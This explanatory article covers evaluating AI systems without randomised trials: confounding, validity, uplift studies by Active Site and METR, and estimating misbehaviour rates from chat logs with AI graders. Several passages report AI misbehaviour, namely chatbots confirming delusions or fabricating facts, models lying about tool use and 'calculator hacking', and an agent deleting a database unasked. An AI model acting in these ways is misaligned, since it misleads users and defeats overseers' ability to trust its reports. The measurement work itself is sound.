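# Evaluating AI Systems Without Randomised Trials: Deployment Data, Early Access, Case Studies and Single-System Designs

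## What does a randomised trial settle, and what other evidence is there?

In a randomised trial of an AI system, chance decides who gets the system. Researchers might recruit two hundred programmers, toss a coin for each, give the tool to those who get heads, and compare how the two groups perform. The difference between the groups is an estimate of *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the system than without it. Medicine has relied on such trials for decades to test drugs. They are newer in AI, but *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes them as a growing influence on decisions about AI.

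Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from sources other than randomised trials, such as conversation logs, accident reports, pilots with selected customers and careful accounts of single projects. Whether the lack of a trial matters depends on the question, and people who argue about what an AI system "does" are often asking different questions.

### Four questions about a system

The simplest question, which we can call existence, is whether a system can do something at all. If an AI agent deletes a company's database even once without being told to, then agents of that kind can do it, and a comparison group wouldn't make that any more certain. But the absence of a behaviour in testing doesn't show that a system can't do it. A system that misbehaves once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred runs without misbehaving.

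A claim about how often a system does something needs a denominator, which is a count of the occasions on which the behaviour could have occurred. Those occasions also have to resemble the ones the claim is about. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a study by Draelos and colleagues in which physicians assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 medical questions from patients. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This is solid evidence that the chatbots can give dangerous advice, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that the percentages are not rates for routine use, because the study was a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for failures.

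Attribution is the question of whether the system caused one particular outcome. It is harder to answer than it looks, and the standard example comes from medicine. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes a hypothetical, well-conducted trial in which 30% of headaches clear up within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away, and the question is whether the aspirin was the cause.

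Of a hundred people like Ann, thirty would recover with aspirin and twelve without it. If all twelve are among the thirty, aspirin cured the other eighteen, or 60% of the thirty. If none of the twelve are among the thirty (aspirin somehow prolonged their headaches), it cured all thirty. So the chance that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%, and a bigger trial of the same kind won't narrow the range. In general, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the outcome's rate with the treatment divided by its rate without. A ratio above 2 therefore means the treatment more likely than not caused the outcome, but this may also be true when the ratio is below 2.

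Ann's case doesn't show the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person, task or case without the treatment or system. Nobody can observe it, and a comparison group only puts bounds on it. Details of the individual case can sometimes give stronger evidence of the cause. If an agent's log records the command that wiped the files, and nobody else had access to them, that removes most of the doubt about whether the agent caused the loss.

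The last of the four questions is about effect, or what changes because people use the system. It concerns an average over many people, so we don't need to know what would have happened to each person without the system. We only need the average outcome, which we can estimate from a group of similar people who don't have it. This is the only one of the four questions that inherently requires a comparison group, and testing the system alone doesn't answer it. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, which Mukundan and colleagues also report, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those with help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their ordinary resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Users left out information and didn't follow good recommendations, and models misinterpreted what users wrote.

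Researchers also can't rely on people's predictions of how much a tool will help. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), tasks done with AI assistance took almost a minute longer than people had predicted.

### How a useless tool can appear to save time

Suppose a firm introduces an AI tool that has no effect on working time. Its staff do easy tasks, which take 1 hour, and hard tasks, which take 5. They like using the tool for easy tasks but tend not to use it for hard ones. At the end of the quarter, the records look like this.

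| | Easy tasks (1 hour each) | Hard tasks (5 hours each) | Total hours | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 80 | 20 | 180 | 1.8 hours |
| Without the tool | 20 | 80 | 420 | 4.2 hours |

The average task takes 1.8 hours with the tool and 4.2 without, an apparent saving of 57% that comes entirely from the mix of tasks. This is *confounding*, in which a difference between users and non-users (here, between the tasks done with and without the tool) affects the outcome and an observer mistakes it for an effect of the system. More records wouldn't help, because ten million tasks with the same pattern of use would only give the same 57% more precisely.

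Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, an economist and a philosopher, write the general problem as a short equation. In words:

observed difference = average effect of the treatment + imbalance in everything else that affects the outcome

In the firm's records, the left-hand side is −2.4 hours, the average effect is 0, and the imbalance accounts for the whole −2.4. An analyst who had recorded each task's difficulty could remove the imbalance by comparing easy tasks with easy tasks and hard with hard, and would find no difference in either group. This correction would be impossible if difficulty had not been recorded. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a doctor gives one of two drugs to the patients he thinks are sicker. Researchers can recover a fair comparison if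 they know how he chose and have data on the patient characteristics he used. If either is missing, they need further assumptions, which data can rarely test.

Adjustment can greatly change the estimated strength of an association. Dawid and colleagues discuss a study of Mediator, a French diabetes drug, that compared 27 patients who had unexplained heart valve disease with 54 who did not. The odds of having taken the drug were about 40 times higher in the first group. After adjustment for body mass, diabetes and use of a related drug, the odds ratio fell to 17 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83), less than half the raw figure. The association was still strong, and the French authorities withdrew the drug.

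Randomisation deals with the imbalance term even if nobody knows what is in it. If the firm splits its 200 tasks at random into two halves, each half will contain roughly 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, with an average of about 3 hours, even if no one has noticed that difficulty matters. Luck alone would still typically make the two averages differ by about 17 minutes, or by about 55 minutes with 20 tasks instead of 200. Deaton and Cartwright stress that randomisation makes the imbalance zero on average over imagined repetitions of the trial, but sets no limit on the imbalance in the one trial actually run. A larger trial makes a large imbalance less likely, and a confidence interval gives the reader an idea of how much luck might be involved.

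Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time, but a company can send the same request to two AI models. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, call this shadow evaluation when the old and new models both answer live requests and users see only the old model's answers. Researchers can then compare both models' answers to the same request to judge which is better, but they still can't observe what users would have done with the new model's answer.

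Confounding has a close relative. *Selection bias* is error that arises because the people, tasks or cases under observation differ from those the claim is about. Early adopters of AI tools tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people, an example that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives. Compare them with non-adopters, and their skill passes for an effect of the tool, which is confounding. Take their results as a forecast for the whole workforce, and the error is selection bias, even if the comparison among the early adopters was perfectly fair. (The guidelines use the term "selection bias" for the unfair comparison too. Usage varies between fields.)

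### What randomisation leaves open

Methodologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and randomisation mainly helps with one of them. *Internal validity* is whether a study is right about cause and effect in the cases it studied. Even a properly randomised trial can lose it if members of the control group secretly use an AI system or the developer updates the model halfway through.

*Construct validity* is whether the thing measured is the thing the claim is about. Random assignment has no bearing on it. Mukundan and colleagues consider a trial in which AI-written clinical summaries cut the time doctors spend on paperwork. Such a trial would show that the summaries save time, but not that they preserve clinical meaning, because measuring time would not reveal errors such as changing a "possible drug reaction" to a "drug allergy". A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly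 a thousand high-school mathematics students shows how the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but after the researchers removed it, they did worse than students who had never had it. A trial that measured only practice scores would have made a sound comparison and found a benefit, but it would have misled a school that wanted its students to learn mathematics.

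*External validity* is whether a finding holds for other people, settings, times or model versions. A finding may not carry over simply because the mix of tasks is different. In the *Cognitive offloading* experiment, AI assistance took about 26 seconds off difficult tasks and made no detectable difference to easy ones. Two trials with different shares of difficult tasks could therefore both be correct and still report different average effects. If researchers know the shares, they can reweight the results to match a new setting. But reweighting cannot estimate the effect on a kind of task the trial left out, however much data the trial collected. Chou and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers only routine debugging, after which users start using the agent to move code between systems.

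The same difficulty arises constantly with new model versions. A trial assigns people to a particular model with a particular interface, and the result is specific to that combination. The *Principles and Guidelines* offer a template for an honest claim, in which the author states the population, the access condition, the size of the effect, the alternative and the period, then adds that going beyond this scope "requires additional evidence". The template is useful because many headline claims about AI and productivity would not fit it.

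An average can also hide differences between individuals. If a tool saves half its users an hour a day and slows the other half down by an hour a day, the average effect is zero. Deaton and Cartwright note that a trial identifies the mean of the individual effects, but that identifying their median or spread requires further assumptions.

Deaton and Cartwright conclude that trials deserve no special status and that the best method depends on what one wants to find out and what one already knows. Chou and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Netflix, still call experiments the "gold standard" for how real users behave when they encounter something new, and object only to treating them as the sole arbiter. The two positions are fairly close, because Deaton and Cartwright grant that a trial can work with very little prior knowledge. Such knowledge is often scarce in AI because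 the tools are new and nobody has a settled account of who uses them for which tasks. This is a strong reason to randomise where possible when measuring a system's effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead aim for a rich description of how people work with the system. Such a description is valuable for seeing how a system might help somebody, but it doesn't show whether the volunteer would have managed without the system.

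### Four other kinds of evidence

*Deployment data* are the records that accumulate while a system is in ordinary use, such as conversations, agent logs, accident reports and output figures. The medical precedent is post-marketing surveillance, in which regulators and researchers monitor a drug after it goes on sale. In the Mediator affair, one study used the records of over a million diabetic patients. Deployment data are best suited to measuring how often something happens, because the records often include the denominator needed to calculate a rate. They are evidence of a system's effect only to the extent that the analyst can deal with confounding.

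*Restricted release* means supplying an AI system to chosen users, under conditions, before or instead of general release. It resembles expanded access in medicine, where patients with no good alternative receive an unapproved treatment outside a trial. It is good for finding out what can happen, because outsiders try things that the developer did not think of, and it gives a first rough idea of how often those things happen among those users. Because someone chose the users, selection bias is a constant concern.

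A *case-level study* examines one or a few uses, projects or incidents in detail, as a doctor does in a case report on a single patient. It can prove that something can happen, and it is the natural method for attribution, which depends mostly on the details of the case. One type is the open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an AI agent a long, real-world task once or a few times and judge it mainly by reading what it did.

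A *single-system design* measures one person, team or system repeatedly, with and without an intervention. Its medical predecessor is the N-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatments in random order. Of the four alternatives, it is the one designed to measure an intervention's effect. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) stresses that this effect is an average over periods of one individual's life, not an average over individuals. If a programmer compares her own days or weeks with and without a tool and finds that it slows her down, her colleagues would still have to run the test themselves to learn whether it slows them down too.

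## Why are randomised trials of AI slow, costly or hard to fill?

Most randomised trials of AI are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners about 16 uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If researchers split 110 people evenly into two groups and record only success or failure, they can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 37% to 63%.

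Two research projects whose organisers have written candidly about their difficulties, one in biology and one in software, illustrate most of the reasons.

### Time and staff

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. Models had started to beat experts on written biology tests, raising concern that they could help an amateur make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour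 sessions, everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

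AI may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later added an analysis pooling all the tasks, which suggests that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

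The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to one organiser's personal account on the website of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do. Four new frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) came out while it was running. The researchers gave the AI group GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so the treatment was not quite the same at the end as at the beginning. The paper appeared in February 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already lists measurements of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

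The organiser thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, and that money matters less. Staff have to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit participants and keep a laboratory running for weeks. A trial costs about as much as written biology tests for AI models, two of which the organiser puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A developer can rerun a written test on every new model, but the organiser says models now beat most such tests within months.

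This is persuasive for a first trial, where the team has to work everything out from scratch. (The account also advertises jobs at Active Site.) It is less persuasive for a trial large enough to give a clear answer, because extra participants need wages, supervision and bench space. Active Site had too few participants to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate.

### People who won't work without AI

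A trial also needs people who will accept either condition. In early 2025, METR could still find them among programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they already knew well. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools. They completed 246 tasks.

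Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this. The effect of that chance difference is the imbalance term in Deaton and Cartwright's equation. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the result. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI may well help more on small or unfamiliar projects.

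The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The second estimate was off by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take, since the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6 in both conditions, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI.

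This is a serious problem for surveys, the cheapest alternative to a trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey can't show how much the other respondents overstated theirs.

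METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published two estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

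Both intervals include zero. METR still believes AI was probably speeding these developers up by then, partly because of what participants said in conversation. It regards the figures as only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, and in its progress report it calls the method "now unreliable".

METR's trial was difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common, though it thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

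METR expects the result to understate the speed-up because developers may not submit the tasks on which AI would save the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of 10%. The same selection bias occurs if the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part.

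METR relies on developers' judgement of where AI helps, which it showed in 2025 to be poor. Its argument still holds if developers overestimate the saving, as long as the withheld tasks would benefit more, on average, than the submitted ones. This is plausible, since people can rank tasks correctly while overestimating all of them, but METR can't confirm it from the trial because nobody timed the withheld tasks. METR also notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

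Other problems made the comparison less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was, again hiding a speed-up. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

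Even when control participants are willing to work without AI, keeping them from using it takes effort. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines, as well as messaging apps through which participants might get help. Four of its 76 control participants still reported using AI tools occasionally. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, fewer workplaces operate without it, so comparing against a control group without AI becomes less useful.

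### Rare outcomes

Some of the most important effects of AI are on events that seldom happen. Suppose an AI tool for doctors reduces the share of patients who have a serious complication from 2.0% to 1.8%. Among a million patients, this would spare 2,000 people. To detect it, a trial would need roughly this many patients in each arm (that is, each group):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

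Here p₁ and p₂ are the two complication rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the tool has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Putting in 0.020 and 0.018 gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.000004 ≈ 73,000

or about 146,000 patients altogether.

The number is so large because chance also produces differences between the arms. With 73,000 patients in each arm, we would expect about 1,460 complications without the tool and 1,314 with it, a difference of 146. Chance typically moves this difference by about 52, so an effect of 146 stands out. With 10,000 patients in each arm, the expected difference would be 20 and chance would typically move it by about 19, so the trial would miss the benefit more than four times out of five. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed,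 because the difference is squared in the denominator.

These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. A trial of a tool for doctors usually has to randomise doctors or clinics rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has used the tool with one patient may treat the next one differently. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 patients per doctor, even a ρ of 0.01 almost doubles the sample, to around 146,000 patients and 1,460 doctors in each arm.

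The same arithmetic explains much of Active Site's result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control group's 6.6% success rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each arm, but it had only 76 and 77. Researchers can get more information from a small trial by measuring something more common than the outcome they care about, as Hong and colleagues did when they counted completed steps. But they then need a reason to think that people who complete more steps will eventually finish more often.

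### Dangerous uses

Some trials would be unethical even with unlimited staff and money, such as one that randomly assigned volunteers to try to make a dangerous pathogen and counted how many succeeded. Active Site's participants instead worked with a virus not known to cause disease. An ethics board approved the protocol, and a panel that included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results.

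Safe substitutes make the trial possible but somewhat reduce its construct validity. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate tasks, whereas someone who meant harm would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. AI might help either more or less with the parts they left out.

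The trial also tested novices working alone, and the organiser expects studies of expert teams to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and such research needs closer oversight. Even when these studies go ahead, outsiders may never see them. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16, because of commercial or security concerns.

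### How could trials be faster?

Active Site's organiser proposes to separate trials from product launches. Roughly every six months, a dedicated team would test several models together, perhaps with pooled money from AI companies or through government AI safety institutes. The results would show how far to trust the quicker tests that developers run in between. The plan assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and that the risk in the meantime is tolerable, which would not be true of a dangerous model that anyone can download. It also assumes that later trials will be quicker to set up than the first. The team could easily give participants one more model, but separate results for each model would require more participants, because Active Site's four and five successes leave very few to split between models.

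METR's proposals mostly address the refusal problem. It suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out or withhold tasks. This assumes that higher pay will persuade people to cooperate and that short, intensive work resembles their usual work. The cost may also keep rising. At the 2025 rate, the developer who avoided twenty-hour tasks would be paid $3,000 to do one without AI, compared with $300 with AI.

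Another option is to randomise whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hide particular tasks, but they would have more reason to refuse to take part, as METR acknowledges, and the trial would need enough people willing to give up AI completely. The design is also less sensitive, because it compares different people rather than tasks done by the same person. METR's first trial would have compared two groups of eight developers.

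Researchers can avoid both kinds of refusal by setting the task themselves and giving everyone some AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a trial is easier to fill because nobody has to work without AI, but it measures only how much the newer model adds to the older one. The result also applies to research work in general only if one programming exercise is a fair sample of it.

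In medicine, some of the evidence from an old trial can be reused. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a design called BRIDGE for models that flag high-risk patients, to whom doctors then offer something extra, such as an additional scan. Suppose a trial has already measured the benefit of the scan among patients whom an old model flagged. A new model will flag some of the same patients and some different ones, so that

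average benefit with the new model = s × benefit among patients both models flag + (1 − s) × benefit among patients only the new model flags

where s is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model would also have flagged. The old trial already has data on the first group, so the new trial can recruit mainly from the second. In one pair of breast cancer models, s was 46.6%, and in simulations the design cut the number of new participants by 46.6%, saving more than $2.8 million. But the overlap depends heavily on the models. For another pair, which their developers had trained to predict different things, it was 2.5%.

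BRIDGE assumes that the patients, the treatment and the way of measuring outcomes have not changed since the old trial, and that doctors follow both models' advice equally. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for testing these assumptions. The method would be hard to extend to chatbots, because two chatbots rarely give identical answers and what happens next depends on how the user responds.

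A health system could also randomly assign whole clinics to have an AI tool or not, and keep that assignment while the developer updates the model. Each version would then be compared with clinics working without the tool over the same period. The combined result would measure the effect of giving clinics a regularly updated tool, and would apply to the next version only if that update resembled the earlier ones. It would be a poor guide if, for example, the tool went from checking doctors' notes to recommending treatments. Alternatively, a trial could use the same snapshot of the model throughout, which is one of the solutions Paskov and colleagues list. This keeps what is being tested constant, but assumes that people will still care about that version when the results arrive.

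Their list also includes phased roll-outs, and hospitals could make a brief randomised version the default for new AI tools. When a hospital introduces a tool ward by ward, some wards have to wait anyway, and a lottery could decide which ones. The waiting wards would be the control group for a few weeks. This assumes that their staff don't start using a similar tool on their own, that a short delay does patients no serious harm, and that the effect appears within weeks. A month may be long enough to find out whether a note-writing tool saves doctors time, because they write notes for every patient, but it would be far too short for one hospital to detect a fall in complications from 2.0% to 1.8%.

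## What do usage logs show about how often a system misbehaves?

Most randomised trials are too small to study rare events. Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations, enough to count events that happen once in ten thousand, and counting them doesn't require a comparison group. But somebody has to define misbehaviour, and since no team can read millions of conversations, another AI model usually does the counting.

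### From conversations to a rate

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might lead people to believe false things or to hand over their moral judgements and personal decisions. They started with 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website over about a week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of the rest from "none" to "severe" using written definitions. We call a model or person that labels outputs in this way a *grader*. The rate is the number of conversations with a given label divided by the number in the sample.

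The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Because the sample is so large, chance would typically change this figure by less than 0.005 percentage points. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

The rate depends heavily on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if Claude stayed the same.

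It also describes only the conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues studied consumer use, so their figure doesn't cover businesses that build Claude into their own products. They excluded conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because they didn't think Claude should empower those users. Because they examined conversations one at a time, they would struggle to detect dependence that builds up over months of separate chats.

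Finally, a conversation with the "potential" for harm may not have led to any. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

### When the count is zero

Sometimes the grader finds nothing. The true rate may still be above zero, but the size of the sample puts a limit on it. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

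(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same calculation to a sample of 100,000 conversations. If the sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, which would be 3,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

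The rule assumes that conversations are independent and the grader is perfect. Suppose the 100,000 conversations come from 10,000 people with ten each, and the behaviour occurs in either all of a person's conversations or none of them. The sample then contains only 10,000 independent observations, and the limit rises to 30 per 100,000. If the grader also misses half of all cases, the limit doubles to 60 per 100,000.

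### Mistakes by the grader

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases of misbehaviour it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. When misbehaviour is rare, even a grader with excellent specificity may flag more harmless conversations than real cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%, so it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations.

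| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 9 | 50 | 59 |

The grader reports 59 cases, nearly six times the true number, and about 85% of its flags are false. An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate is the sum of the correct and the false flags:

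observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.00059 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1), or about 0.0001, the correct rate of 10 per 100,000.

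The specificity is hard to measure precisely enough for this correction. If the analyst believed it was 99.96% when it was really 99.95%, the corrected rate would be 21 per 100,000, twice the true rate, and if she believed it was 99.94%, the corrected rate would be negative. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 190,000 harmless conversations by hand.

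Having people check only the flagged conversations takes much less work. A million conversations would produce about 590 flags, of which the checkers would confirm 90. Dividing those 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 100 real cases in a million, again the right answer. This method removes the false alarms without an estimate of specificity, but it still requires an estimate of sensitivity, and the company's privacy rules must let staff read the conversations.

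Many published rates have no such correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically give the grader's raw figure without a confidence interval, and recommends a calibration set labelled by both people and the grader. If human labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) suggests restricting the grader's error rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a rule of thumb from practice for starting to correct, when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is more than eight-tenths of the measured rate.

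No formula can correct the count from a grader that misses nearly every fault. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations that contained faults, which left nothing to scale up. Even when graders with such low sensitivity flag 10% of conversations as faulty, the paper estimates that the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

These problems affect how much we should trust the 0.076% for Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their grader's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. By that measure, a conversation that a person called "moderate" and the grader called "severe" counts as agreement. If the grader wrongly rated 0.05% of the non-severe conversations as severe, these would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. The screening model also lost a little over 10% of the conversations it should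 have kept, which would make the reported rate too low. Both possible errors are much larger than the sampling error.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Logs don't exist until people use a model, so they can't directly show how often an unreleased one will misbehave. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for forecasting this, called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast misbehaviour rate. After the release, the same grader with the same instructions checks the new model's real replies to test the forecast.

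The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to inventing the results of a web search. The sample excluded OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use of the API or the coding agent Codex. Some of these omissions could matter a lot, because people may choose a temporary chat when the subject is sensitive.

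In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next in 12 of 13 cases (92%), counting only those where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One of OpenAI's existing tests, made up of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%).

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four involve GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They reconstructed the forecasts for the other nine, which involve models already in use. Three of the older test's six misses were ties, in which no model produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. With smaller changes included, the score was 20 of 27 against 16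 of 27.

Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% but left out a less favourable comparison. A forecaster could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption across the 20 categories, and it did not. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20, about what chance would give, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

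It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating a forecast of no change in 8 of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

The forecasts for individual behaviours ranged from excellent to useless. The rates here are per 100,000 replies.

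| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

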